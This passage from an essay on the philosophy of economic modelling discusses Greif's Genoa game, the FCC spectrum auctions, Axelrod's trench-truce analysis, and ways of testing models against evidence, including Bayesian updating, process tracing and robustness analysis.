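The game about the podestà provides a different formula, in which hiring an outsider with a modest force causes rival clans to keep the peace. Genoa itself might supply the comparisons needed to test it, because the podestà usually changed every year. If some podestà brought many more soldiers than others, one could check whether conflict was more common under the strongest and the weakest than under the rest, as Greif's conditions imply. If they all brought about the same number, we couldn't test this from the records.

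A hypothesis about why the peace lasted can leave out who created the office of podestà. But Mongin reports the objection that the German Emperor was behind its creation, and if so, the clans may have kept the peace because they feared him. In that case the size of the podestà's force made little difference. Genoa's later defiance of the Emperor counts against this.

### Does this undersell the derivation?

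A defender of game theory can object that a model also lets us derive results that we couldn't find by looking at a list of categories. In the model, the seller earns the same on average under the first-price and second-price rules, which someone who knew only that the first-price rule lowers bids might not expect. The higher of the two bidders' values is about $67 on average, and the lower is about $33. The winner pays half of the higher value under the first-price rule and the whole of the lower value under the second-price rule, so the seller gets about $33 on average either way.

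In her 2013 Keynes Lecture, *What if?*, Morgan defends this kind of exercise more generally. She argues that outsiders underrate the role of imagination in economics, and that economists learn to translate between a model's world and ours by asking what would happen in the model if something changed.

The auction result shows both the value and the limits of derivation. With the risk-averse bidders described earlier, the seller gets about $44 under the first-price rule and still $33 under the second-price rule. An actual seller therefore can't use the derivation to choose the better rule without evidence about the bidders. But it gives her a reason to find out their attitude to risk, which she might not have thought to do. The model shows which conditions might matter and how, so "categories" is too weak a word for what it supplies. The objection is still partly right, because the model doesn't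 show that any of those conditions hold.

Some defenders say instead that models give us insight, even without empirical support. Alexandrova and Northcott reply that insight into why something happened would be an explanation, so it would need empirical support too. They accept that economists, like mathematicians, have developed new concepts and proofs, but they value these only if they help people working on actual problems.

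We may also be able to connect the model to the history without solving a new game. *How Narratives Can Deidealize Models* (Quack 2024) uses a case from economics to argue that narratives can help to de-idealise a model. This is relevant to Genoa because Alexandrova leaves aside the narrative part of the analytic narrative. A historian might add, for example, that the clans' leaders had trouble controlling their allies. That would make the account more realistic, but we would still need a reason to think that clans whose leaders have this trouble go to war with each other when a threat fades. Without a new derivation, that reason would have to come from evidence.

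### Can a template that fits anything guide research?

If anyone can fill in the blank as they like, it seems the model can never be wrong. Suppose the auction house runs its trial and finds that the first-price rule doesn't lower bids. A defender can say that these bidders enjoyed winning too much, and that the formula applies to some other x. This resembles Green and Shapiro's complaint that some version of rational choice theory will fit any behaviour.

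The reply is that the closed hypothesis was wrong, and filling the blank differently produces a new hypothesis that needs its own test. The open formula makes no claim, so tests can neither refute nor confirm it. Its protection from refutation is a problem only if someone credits the model with the successes and blames the circumstances for the failures.

A template that is safe from refutation could still be useless. How well it guides research depends on how often it leads to true hypotheses, and whether other methods would have done better with the same effort. In *Getting Tough on Armchair Models*, Alexandrova and Northcott propose that philosophers make this comparison instead of just describing possible uses for models. They quote the biologist E. O. Wilson, who guessed that no more than 10% of the mathematical models in theoretical biology have any lasting value. From several case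 studies, they tentatively conclude that such models contribute a lot to economics, but not enough to justify what economists invest in them. Northcott likewise thinks the debate about explanation should focus less on whether models can play the role their defenders claim than on how well they actually play it.

If models are useful only as sources of hypotheses, there is no special reason to prefer rational-choice models. Northcott would accept hypotheses from Marxist economics, computer simulations or the study of networks if they proved equally useful. Greif's games are useful in one respect, because without them few people would have thought to ask whether the podestà was too weak for anyone to bribe him credibly. Historians can investigate that question using documents such as contracts and records of how many soldiers he brought.

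### Is finding the right category already part of explaining?

Vitale saw the podestà as an administrator, but Greif presents him as an armed third party with good reasons to side against an attacker. If Greif is right, he seems to have done more than propose a hypothesis, because he has identified what kind of institution the podesteria was. Hédoin (2017) makes a related argument, that analytic narratives fit well with a view of institutions as rules in equilibrium. On that view, a description of the equilibrium also describes the institution.

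Classification can explain. When a doctor tells a patient that her fever is malaria, she learns why she is ill. The diagnosis explains her illness because researchers have established that malaria parasites cause fevers, and because a blood test can show that she has the parasites. Without that knowledge, "malaria" would just be a name for a type of fever.

Northcott makes a similar point by comparing economics with physics. When two positively charged bodies don't move apart, physicists still believe that the bodies repel each other, because Coulomb's law, which describes this force, has succeeded in laboratories and they are confident that the same force operates elsewhere. Northcott thinks economic causes are usually too unstable to justify the same confidence. One well-known study found a case in which a higher minimum wage increased employment. When the effect didn't appear in other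 circumstances, researchers assumed that a higher minimum wage didn't tend to increase employment there, and didn't look for a hidden force that was outweighing the effect. Northcott therefore denies that economic theory provides even partial explanations by correctly identifying some of the causes.

A category can be part of an explanation only if we already know that things in that category have the effect and that the case belongs in it. For Genoa, the category and the hypothesis are hard to separate. Calling the peace before 1164 a case of mutual deterrence means saying that each clan held back because the other was armed. A historian who accepts the label before finding out whether the clans feared each other has assumed the causal claim that needs testing.

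## What do the spectrum auctions and the trench truces show?

Historians can't rerun 1164 with the Emperor still threatening Genoa, but economists who design auctions can test their rules on volunteers before anyone bids real money. They did this for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies and held its first spectrum auction in July 1994. Guala (2001), in *Building economic machines*, counts the FCC auctions among the few cases of economic engineering that have been widely praised and copied.

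Both sides of the dispute over models also cite the trench truces of the First World War, a case where nobody could test anything in advance. Enemy soldiers often tacitly agreed not to kill each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained these truces with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What the FCC had to sell

The FCC used to award most licences after hearings in which applicants argued that their plans served the public. The hearings became political, so in the 1980s Congress authorised lotteries instead, and in 1993 it allowed auctions. A licence gave a firm the right to use one block of spectrum in one area, for mobile phones and similar devices. The FCC divided the country into 51 major trading areas, which it subdivided into 492 basic ones, with four blocks for sale in each. The government wanted the spectrum used efficiently. It also wanted to prevent a few firms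 from buying everything, and to give some advantages to small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or minorities.

Auctions in other countries had gone badly. New Zealand used the second-price rule without a minimum bid. A student bid $5 for a small-town television station's licence and got it for nothing because nobody else had bid. In Australia in 1993, an unknown bidder beat Rupert Murdoch and other major bidders, then failed to pay, and the rules contained no penalty. Neither problem can occur in the simple auction model with two bidders, because there is always a second bid and the winner always pays.

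### How far theory went

The FCC had to decide whether bidders in its spectrum auctions should see each other's bids. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million to whoever holds it, and three firms estimate its value at $8 million, $10 million and $12 million. If each bids its estimate, the firm that overestimated wins and pays $2 million more than the licence is worth. Firms that fear this "winner's curse" bid cautiously. In an open auction, their rivals' bids help them judge the licence's value, so they may bid more. But seeing the bids also makes it easier to collude. Theorists could describe both effects but couldn't say which was larger. According to Alexandrova and Northcott, John McMillan, a theorist working for the FCC, called the choice of an open auction a judgement call and didn't explain its basis in any detail.

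The designers also had to decide whether to accept bids on packages of licences. A phone company might value Chicago or Minneapolis at $4 million alone, but both together at $12 million. If it bids $6 million for each and wins only Chicago, it has overpaid by $2 million. A package bid removes that risk. But if two local firms want one city each and value it at $7 million, each may hold back, hoping the other will raise its bid enough to beat the package, even though the licences are worth $14 million to them in total. The better rule depended on how much more the licences were worth together, which nobody knew.

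Theory was a clearer guide to timing. A firm that wants a cluster of licences can plan better if all of them are on sale at once. The practical objections were that bidders might lose track of so many licences and that the auction might never end. The designers kept the simultaneous sale and added stopping rules and penalties for withdrawing bids.

No available model covered the whole auction. Most assumed a single item for sale, and all assumed perfectly rational bidders. They also left out limits on what firms could spend. The models could not be de-idealised, because nobody at the time could solve versions with more realistic assumptions.

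### Plott's tests

Charles Plott and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) worked on the design from autumn 1993 to autumn 1994. They ran mock auctions in which they gave each student a piece of paper stating what a licence was worth to that student. They therefore knew who should win if the auction was efficient, meaning that each licence went to whoever valued it most.

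In one type of auction the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until only one was left. Some students stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they didn't want. The resulting price bubble was larger when bidders could see who was still in. Plott knew of no theoretical foundation for this.

The tests also showed that a rule's effect tended to depend on the other rules and on how the software implemented them. Theory usually couldn't predict these interactions. Alexandrova reports that even in 1997, Plott said nobody knew how the winner's curse would operate with a sequence of bids and licences that were worth more together. So to counter it, the designers supplemented open bidding with adjustable minimum increases and a requirement to keep bidding.

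This is why Plott's team tested each set of rules as a whole, and again after each significant change. Students first took part in auctions on the FCC's software. The team then paid them to sabotage the auction, for example by withdrawing and then bidding again, and to keep diaries of what they tried. Finally, a separate program repeated the FCC program's calculations to check for errors.

By the time of the later experiments, the FCC had chosen an open auction without package bids. In the final design, it offered all the licences at once, over many rounds, and bidders saw each other's bids after each round. A new bid on a licence had to exceed the highest bid by a set increment of between 5% and 20%. A firm that bid too little could bid on fewer licences later, unless it used one of its five waivers. Firms paid a deposit, from which the FCC subtracted any penalties for withdrawal. No firm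 could hold more than 45 megahertz in one area, and favoured bidders received credits of 10% to 40% on certain licences. The auction ended when a round brought no new bids. The full rules were more than 130 pages long.

Seven auctions between 1994 and 1996 sold several thousand licences for $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. This revenue isn't strong evidence for the auction design, because phone companies may have valued the spectrum more than anyone had guessed, and nobody sold the same licences under other rules for comparison.

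Efficiency is harder still to measure because firms keep their valuations secret, so the evidence for it is indirect. Similar licences sold for similar prices, many firms obtained the clusters they wanted, and few licences changed hands in the following years. Experimenters also ran laboratory auctions with the same rules, roughly the same number of licences and their best guesses at the firms' valuations. Prices in the real auction moved much as they had in the laboratory, where the results were efficient. Part of this evidence rests on guesses, but it is much better evidence of efficiency than the large sum the auction raised.

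### Whose success was it?

McMillan and his fellow theorist Preston McAfee gave game theory most of the credit. They wrote that the FCC had preferred a new kind of auction to tested alternatives "because theorists predicted it would induce more competitive bidding". McAfee had advised a prospective bidder, Airtouch Communications.

Alexandrova and Northcott give more credit to the experiments. A theoretical argument may justify trying a rule on students, but using the rule in a multi-billion-dollar sale requires a stronger justification, which they think Plott's tests supplied. Researchers used the models as open formulas from which to draw hypotheses to test. Still, Alexandrova and Northcott accept that the auction could not have succeeded without modern auction theory.

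On their account, we can explain the result only by saying that the whole package, these rules run on this software, caused a quick and efficient sale. The tests don't show how much open bidding contributed, or whether it would help elsewhere. Switzerland also used an ascending auction in 2000, but it allowed bidders to join forces. That reduced nine bidders to four, for four licences, and the government got a fifteenth of what it had hoped for. Someone planning a different auction would want to know why each rule works, and testing the whole package doesn't show that. Theorists at least try to explain it, although Plott's results suggest that a rule may not have one stable effect.

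Nik-Khah (2006), in *What the FCC auctions can tell us about the performativity thesis*, offers a more political explanation. Most of the economists involved worked for telecom companies or the FCC. He argues that the companies shaped the auction's format by steering their consultants' work, and that the FCC and its consultants largely replaced the government's original goals. In his view, the evidence favoured neither package bidding nor the simpler design, and economists took sides for political reasons. *A tale of two auctions* (Nik-Khah 2008) attributes the confusion about what game theorists did to significant omissions in the available accounts.

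Guala replied in *Getting the FCC auctions straight* (2006). He thinks Nik-Khah's story is largely right and admits that his own 2001 article neglected the companies' influence and the changing goals. But he maintains that the science made a difference. John Ledyard, a Caltech economist who researched package bidding, had favoured it from the start. In January 1994 he publicly accepted, in light of Caltech's experiments, that the simpler design was easier to run and could be expected to work. Guala concedes that there may have been a private deal, but knows of no evidence for one. He adds that research on package bidding revived right after the first auctions, which would be odd if political interests alone had defeated it.

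Guala and Nik-Khah are partly explaining different outcomes. Corporate influence could explain why the FCC chose these rules, but not why bidders behaved as they did once the rules were in force. It does affect how we should judge the auctions' success, because meeting the goals is less of an achievement if the consultants helped to replace the original ones with goals they could meet. Guala says that an engineer would be sensible to replace goals in this way. He also concludes that if the auctions are game theory's greatest success, the theory's range must be narrow.

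The argument about money has continued. According to ProMarket's *Was the 2017 FCC Spectrum Auction a Success or a Disappointing Failure* (2020), the economist Glen Weyl pointed out that economists who helped design the 2017 auction had academic and business ties to economists who helped private equity firms profit from it.

### Truces as a repeated game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Axelrod (1984) illustrates the game in *The Evolution of Cooperation* with the payoffs below, relabelled here for the trenches. Our side's payoff is listed first.

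| | Enemy holds fire | Enemy shoots to kill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We hold fire | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| We shoot to kill | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two sides meet only once, both shoot. They also shoot every time if they know how many times they will meet. Neither has a reason to hold fire at the last meeting, so neither has one at the meeting before, and so on back to the first.

The game is different when neither side knows which round will be the last. Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly against each other. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. It also won his second tournament, which had 62 entries.

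Suppose both armies play tit for tat. If our side shoots once and then accepts the enemy's retaliation, we get 5 instead of 3 now, and 0 instead of 3 in the next round, if there is one. Let *w* be the chance of another round. Breaking the truce gains 2 and costs 3*w* on average, so it doesn't pay if

*w ≥ 2/3.*

If we go on shooting instead, we gain 2 now and lose 2 in every later round. We gain nothing overall if *w* is at least one half, so a chance of two thirds protects the truce in both cases.

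Axelrod took his evidence from a history by Tony Ashworth, who had used letters, archives and interviews with veterans. Units faced each other for long periods, and truces arose all along the Western Front despite constant pressure from senior commanders. Some applied only at mealtimes or in certain places. When one side broke a truce, the other retaliated in a limited way. Soldiers showed off their marksmanship on empty barns, which hurt no one but reminded the enemy of the harm they could do. They also taught newcomers the local rules, so a truce could outlast the men who had started it.

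Axelrod's best evidence is how the truces ended. Headquarters began to order frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could fire high on purpose, but they couldn't fake a raid, because their commanders expected prisoners or casualties as proof. Each raid provoked another in return, and the truces collapsed.

### What the letters already explained

Northcott and Alexandrova, in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (2015), chose this case because it is the most famous detailed application of the game to real events, and arguably the best. They agree that much of the evidence is consistent with it. But retaliation was typically three times as strong as the original breach. If both sides had always followed that rule, one shot would have led to three, then nine, then 27, but soldiers developed ways to contain the escalation. Truces also became rituals that soldiers felt morally bound to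 respect. Axelrod acknowledged all this, and said the moral change would be easiest to model as a change in the payoffs.

Truces also existed only about a quarter of the time, by Ashworth's estimate, and overwhelmingly between non-elite units. Many broke down for reasons other than raids, such as tunnelling under enemy trenches or friction between front-line troops and the rest of their own army. Besides shooting or holding fire, infantry also persuaded their gunners to shell the opposing infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop.

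The absence of truces on most of the front is a more serious objection than the frequent breaches. The breaches do conflict with the model if both sides play tit for tat perfectly, because then neither ever breaks the truce. But Axelrod later argued that tit for tat still does well when players make mistakes, provided that it is a little more forgiving. The absence of truces is consistent with the game, since constant shooting is also an equilibrium, but then the game doesn't explain why one sector was quiet and another wasn't.

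A modeller could try to explain the difference by changing the payoffs. Suppose an elite unit values a successful attack at 5.5 instead of 5. The chance of another round needed to sustain a truce then rises from two thirds to five sixths, so truces should be rarer. But the modeller would be taking the reason for this change from Ashworth, who had already explained how the attitudes and incentives of elite units differed.

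Northcott and Alexandrova mainly object that the game added nothing to what the soldiers already knew. The soldiers' letters show that they understood reciprocity and the value of a credible threat. Many also foresaw what raids would do. One soldier wrote a story in which a British unit, ordered to bring back a prisoner or a corpse, makes a deal with the Germans. The Germans hand over a comrade who has just died, after the British promise to bury him decently, and the British report a successful raid.

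The letters support part of Axelrod's explanation, because they suggest that fear of retaliation kept soldiers from shooting. It therefore seems too harsh to say that the model gets nothing right about the truces. But Ashworth had reported the letters before Axelrod wrote, so the evidence for this motive did not come from the model. Northcott and Alexandrova go further and argue that the game was harmful even as a guide to research, because it drew attention away from how truces began and why most sectors had none.

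### Were the soldiers in a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Some critics think the soldiers' payoffs are wrong. The statistician Andrew Gelman, writing for Good Authority, argues that soldiers generally weren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated or not, and notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made this point in 1986. He thinks a simpler explanation is that soldiers who avoided fighting reduced their own risk immediately.

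Suppose that shooting lowers a unit's payoff in the table by 3 because it exposes the unit's men to danger. Shooting at an enemy who holds fire is then worth 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from holding fire. Shooting at an enemy who also shoots is worth −2 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from holding fire. Holding fire is now better whatever the enemy does, so there would be peace even if the two sides met only once.

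A reader defended Axelrod in a comment on Gelman's post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010), saying that Gelman had ignored repetition. In a single encounter, the reader argued, a soldier would do best to shoot and go home to fame and money, but over months of facing the same enemy, cooperation kept him alive. Repetition matters only if soldiers were tempted to shoot, which the reader assumes and Gelman disputes. The defence would need evidence that ordinary infantrymen cared about fame and money. A review of Axelrod's book in The New York Review of Books likewise accepted that the opposing units were in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

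Ashworth's evidence is a better defence. If soldiers held fire only because shooting was dangerous, it is hard to see why they retaliated at three times the strength, or took such care to teach newcomers the rules. Both make sense if they thought peace depended on the threat of retaliation. This supports the idea of reciprocity but doesn't establish the four payoffs. Northcott and Alexandrova note that Axelrod's argument for them is brief and informal.

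They also deny picking an easy target. Later simulations often favoured nastier strategies over tit for tat, but nobody has used the improved theory to re-examine the trenches. Biologists have had similar trouble. In 1995 Kevin Clements and David Stephens found no evidence of cooperation between unrelated animals where the payoffs were known to form a Prisoner's Dilemma. A later review accepted one good example of the game in nature, a virus that Paul Turner and Lin Chao had studied.

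### Why the auctions were easier to explain

Psychologists have published thousands of articles on Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, so laboratory tests alone don't account for the difference between the cases. With practice, most people in these experiments learn to defect in one-off games, as the theory implies. But many cooperate at first, and the number varies with things the game leaves out, such as how the experimenter labels the choices or whether the players are friends. We can't assume that results from students in a laboratory will hold for soldiers under fire.

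Plott faced the same problem, since his experimental subjects were students and the real bidders were telecom companies. But the FCC could make the real auction resemble the laboratory by requiring every bidder to use the rules and software that the students had tried to break. Guala points out that physicists and molecular biologists routinely do this, while people expect social scientists to predict what will happen in settings nobody controls.

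In the trenches, the order to raid came closest to an experiment, because headquarters changed one important condition and truces then broke down. But tunnelling was also increasing, and most of the front had no truce even before raids became common. Comparing sectors where raids began at different times might separate the effects of raids from those of tunnelling. A historian could also check whether truces were rarer where units expected to move on soon, as the condition on *w* implies.

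Payoffs were also easier to establish in the auctions, though only in the laboratory, where the experimenters had assigned them. In the real sale, the experimenters had to compare prices instead. The trenches have no such benchmark, but the letters are good evidence of what soldiers feared and expected. The letters can show that a unit held its fire because it feared retaliation, without showing that its choices had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

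Plott's team could also use its results during the bidding. Plott sat on the committee that advised the FCC during the first auction, and the FCC had reserved the right to speed up the rounds. His experiments had shown that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee knew that changing it would be safe.

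## What would make an outcome count as evidence for a model?

The soldiers' letters are better evidence for Axelrod's explanation of the trench truces than the truces themselves, because the truces would also be likely if soldiers had only wanted to stay out of danger. Bayes' rule makes such comparisons exact. We multiply each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

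Suppose a historian gives a model a probability of 0.3 and its only rival 0.7. The 0.3 is the probability that the cause described in the model brought about the outcome. It can't be the probability that the whole model is true, because every model contains false assumptions.

| Evidence | How likely under the model | How likely under the rival | Calculation | New probability of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
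| The outcome itself | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56) | 0.33 |
| A distinctive implication | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07) | 0.77 |

An outcome that a model makes very likely is only weak evidence for that model if a rival makes it nearly as likely. Observing something that the model implies but the rival makes improbable is strong evidence.

Historians seldom have such numbers, and there may be other explanations nobody has thought of. Still, without even a rough estimate of how likely the outcome was under a rival explanation, we have no basis for saying that the outcome supports the model.

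### Parameters fitted to the outcome

For example, theorists add a payoff for duty to explain why people vote. Suppose citizens' trips to the polling station are spread evenly between 0 and 50 minutes, and each citizen votes if her trip takes no longer than the payoff is worth to her in minutes. If 60% vote, the modeller sets the payoff at 30 minutes, and the model matches the turnout exactly.

But the modeller could have matched a turnout of 20% by choosing 10 minutes, or 90% by choosing 45. The match was certain before anyone counted the votes, whether or not duty affects voting. Both likelihoods in Bayes' rule are therefore 1, and the model's probability stays at 0.3.

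The turnout could support the model if the figure of 30 minutes came from a separate source, such as a survey about how long people would be willing to queue. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the fitted figure and look at a different outcome. If the authorities close some polling stations and every trip takes ten minutes longer, the model implies that turnout will fall to 40%. This tests the model because turnout could easily fall by less.

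An outcome can be evidence for a model even if the modeller knew it in advance. If a modeller knew that turnout was 60% but took every assumption from other sources, the fact that the model matches that figure can still count in its favour. The support is circular only if the outcome is the reason for believing an assumption and the modeller then cites the same outcome as confirmation. Readers often can't tell whether this happened, because modellers rarely publish the versions they discarded.

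### Measuring beliefs and payoffs separately

In January 1917 Germany decided to return to unrestricted submarine warfare, although this made it more likely that the United States would enter the war. Hein Goemans and Mark Fey explained this gamble with a model of leaders who will lose office unless they win decisively. In an invented example, a cautious strategy gives a 10% chance of a decisive victory and a 50% chance of a modest one, while a gamble gives a 20% chance of each. The gamble lowers the overall chance of winning from 60% to 40%, but a leader whose job depends on a decisive victory prefers it.

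Goemans and Fey looked for evidence of what the German leaders believed. *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models* (Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine 2016) reports that Goemans and Fey found it in speeches, reports and armistice negotiations. The leaders feared they would lose office unless peace brought the public some spoils of war. This fear is much better evidence for the model than the decision to gamble, because leaders who had merely misjudged the enemy might also have gambled but would have had no particular reason to fear losing office.

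People also lie or keep quiet about their motives. Some models of international crises assume that a leader makes a threat in public because voters would punish her for backing down, which makes the threat believable. Critics of these models pointed out that leaders hardly ever admit to doing this, but admitting it would reveal that the leader was trying to make war hard to avoid. If one in ten leaders who used the tactic would admit it, and no others would, finding no admission would lower the model's probability only from 0.3 to 0.28.

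Measuring payoffs and other parameters is often harder than finding out what people thought. Branislav Slantchev applied his model of military threats to the Korean War. In the model, the balance of power determines whether a clear Chinese threat could have deterred the United States from advancing north. He measured that balance by the troops in Korea and Manchuria. China had almost 70% of them in September 1950 but perhaps only 57% by October, so a clear threat would have worked in September and failed in October. Lorentzen and colleagues show that other measures change this result. The threat should have worked in October too if one counts China's whole army of more than five million against all American forces in Asia, but it should have failed even in September if one allows for China's lack of armour and air support. An author who picks the measure after seeing which one fits the outcome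 has in effect fitted a parameter.

### Changing one condition

In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of regime change, the poor majority in a democracy can vote to tax the rich, and it gains more from doing so when incomes are very unequal. The rich therefore have more reason to resist or overthrow democracy in unequal countries. One implication is that such countries should be less likely to become democratic.

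In 2013, Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors tested statistically whether inequality affects changes of regime and found "no robust causal relationship" between them. This counts against the model as a general account, but the mechanism might still operate in some countries if something else cancels it out in others.

Thad Dunning proposed one such factor. A government with large oil revenues can pay for public services without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from democracy. Lorentzen and colleagues set out where the two models disagree:

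| Incomes outside the resource sector | Natural resources | Do elites fear redistribution? (Acemoglu and Robinson) | Do elites fear redistribution? (Dunning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly equal | Few | No | No |
| Fairly equal | Many | No | No |
| Unequal | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal | Many | Yes | No |

Only an unequal country with large natural resources can help us choose between the competing models. Studying Norway would not help, because it has oil but is relatively equal. Dunning studied Venezuela, which is unequal and has a lot of oil. When oil revenues were high, the elites did not object to generous public benefits. As revenues fell, politics polarised along class lines, and Hugo Chávez eventually came to power. Dunning's model implies this pattern, and it would be surprising if oil made no difference. But Venezuela is only one country, and other things changed there while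 oil revenues were falling.

### Tracing the steps in between

A correlation between inequality and the fall of democracies would not have settled the matter either, because the model also implies that the rich bring democracies down to stop redistribution. Process tracing can check this. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined regime changes around the world from 1980 to 2000, including seven collapses of democracy in highly unequal countries. They found evidence in only two of the seven that elites had ended democracy to prevent redistribution. In the others, redistribution mattered little, or the new autocrat was a populist who promised more of it than the democracy had delivered.

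A populist autocrat is particularly hard for the model to explain, since the rich are unlikely to have overthrown a democracy to pay more. Carles Boix, who developed a similar theory, replied that the mechanism was more important in much earlier transitions to democracy and is harder to see in recent ones. He may be right, but then the model explains less than its authors hoped, and someone has to look for the mechanism in those earlier cases.

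Lorentzen and colleagues argue that qualitative evidence of this kind can be as convincing as a statistical test. Between 2006 and 2013, six leading journals published 182 articles on international relations or comparative politics that contained formal models. Of these, 72 offered qualitative evidence, often with an apology.

They also suggest a sensible rule for criticising assumptions, which would have improved the dispute over Elster's criticism of *Analytic Narratives*. The critic should propose a replacement that fits the case better and show that it significantly changes the model's conclusions. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard did this for public threats. In crises where democratic leaders had not carried out their threats, they found that the public punished leaders only where it already favoured war. If voters care about the policy and not about consistency, the model's main result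 no longer holds, because a leader gains no credibility by threatening in public.

### Predicting new cases

A forecast is the best protection against fitting a model to the outcome, because the outcome has not happened yet. The economist Daniel McFadden made a well-known forecast for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. He assumed that each commuter chooses the way of travelling that suits her best, given its time and cost. His team used commuters' choices in 1972, before they could use BART, to estimate how much time and cost mattered, and then predicted how they would travel once BART was available to them.

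McFadden reported the results in his 2000 Nobel lecture. The model had predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of commuting trips, and the actual share was 6.2%. The official forecast, from a different type of model, was 15%. McFadden admitted that he was lucky to come so close. Even so, his forecast could have been badly wrong, as a serious rival forecast was.

Commuters' choices are easier to forecast than those of clans or generals, because there are many commuters and one commuter's best choice depends little on what she expects any other to do. Forecasting a game also requires knowing which equilibrium the players will reach. For a unique episode such as the Genoese civil war, there is no second case to forecast, so the closest substitute is to use the model to predict what unexamined documents will show and then read them.

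### Does the study measure what the model is about?

A test can also go wrong because the researcher measures a different effect from the one in the model. In *The empiricists are coming, the empiricists are coming!*, Bueno de Mesquita (2016) explains that a theorist leaves out whatever might interfere and derives what happens when one thing changes and all else stays equal, while an empirical researcher has to convince people that all else really was equal. Scott Ashworth, Christopher Berry and Bueno de Mesquita built their book *Theory and Credibility* (2021) around this shared reasoning.

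Holding all else equal is especially difficult when one person's behaviour affects another's. Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson's *The Commensurability Problem* (2020) distinguishes a direct effect from one that works through information. Suppose an army shells villages where rebels are active. The shells destroy supplies, which reduces rebel attacks by 3 a month. The rebels also take the shelling as a sign that the army is determined to win, which reduces attacks by another 4. A model in which only determined armies shell villages would imply a total fall of 7.

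Suppose a researcher finds a district where gunners chose their targets at random. Random choice is usually ideal for measuring an effect, because shelled and unshelled villages are otherwise alike. But if the rebels know that the choice was random, they learn nothing about the army's determination, and attacks fall by only 3. The estimate is correct, but the researcher would be wrong to reject the model for giving 7 instead of 3, since the model may be correct too.

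In general, according to *The Commensurability Problem* (2020), the estimate matches the total effect in an ideal experiment only if treatment status is a "sufficient statistic" for what the decision-makers know. In the example, knowing whether the army shelled a village would have to tell us everything relevant that the rebels had learned, but it doesn't, because the rebels also know how the gunners chose their targets.

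In *Three facets of causal inference* (2026), Gailmard formally distinguishes identifying an effect from explaining an outcome. An effect is identified if researchers can measure it from data, while an outcome is explained when only one theoretical model is consistent with the data. Explanation in this sense implies identification, but several models may be consistent with an identified effect. Better identification does improve explanation, because a model then has to fit more findings. Dunning's evidence from Venezuela favours his model over Acemoglu and Robinson's, but by this definition his model would explain the events only if no other model under consideration also fitted them.

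Gailmard also considers applying a causal model from one setting to another, which requires knowing how the differences between the settings change the model. Data alone can supply that knowledge only under strict conditions. The blog post *What are we doing in Historical Political Economy?* argues more bluntly that we can learn nothing about one case from a credible estimate in another unless we have a theory that the same mechanism operates in both. That seems a little strong, since finding an effect in twenty varied cases is some reason to expect it in the next, but it is about right when we have only one or two historical cases.

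### Can varying the idealisations support a result?

All of these tests use evidence from outside the model. Economists spend much of their time on something else, which is deriving a known result again from different assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that this gives us reason to trust the result. They sort a model's assumptions by purpose:

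- Substantial assumptions describe the causal mechanism, and the modeller hopes they are realistic.
- Galilean assumptions leave out other causes.
- Tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics manageable.

Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters has two identical regions. Farm workers can't move between them, but factory workers can. Manufacturers want to be near a large market because large-scale production is cheaper and shipping is costly, and workers want to be where more goods are made. Competition and the need to serve farmers elsewhere encourage manufacturers to spread out. Krugman found that industry in the model concentrates in one region when economies of scale are large, firms have a lot of market power and transport is cheap.

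To derive industrial clusters, Krugman assumed, unrealistically, that a fixed fraction of every shipment melts away like an iceberg. Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues later assumed transport costs proportional to the quantity shipped and a different mathematical form for consumers' preferences, and got the same main result. In Hotelling's model of two shops, by contrast, changing the form of transport costs reversed the result. We therefore have some reason to think that Krugman's clusters result from the mechanism he proposed, whereas Hotelling's may depend on the mathematical form he chose for transport costs.

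Adding a cost for shipping farm goods changed Krugman's result, because industry can then stay dispersed even when manufactures are cheap to ship. Kuorikoski and colleagues read this as the discovery of a cause the original model had left out, rather than as a sign that the original result was an artefact.

One argument for testing a model's robustness is that if several different false assumptions lead to the same result, it is less likely that any one of them is responsible. We can then be more confident that the result follows from the model's substantial assumptions, provided that these are realistic to begin with. Proponents of this argument do not claim that robustness is empirical confirmation.

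Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis helps people find hypotheses but does not confirm them. They argued that some idealisations always remain, so we can't conclude that what the models have in common describes a real mechanism. Replacing the assumption of iceberg transport costs doesn't help if the result depends on another false assumption that nobody has replaced. They also argued that the models are rarely independent. Modellers choose their assumptions from the same toolbox, often in order to get a particular result, and the shared framework may produce that result.

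Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that no model ever gets rid of all its idealisations. If one falsehood were enough to stop a model from representing a cause, a physicist who used a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not be representing gravity. They say independence requires only that the particular falsehoods distort the models in different ways, even if the models share everything else. The assumptions of a melting shipment and a proportional charge are both false, but there is no reason to expect them to cause the same error. They add that economists can build a reputation by showing that a rival's result is fragile, so not everyone is trying to preserve it.

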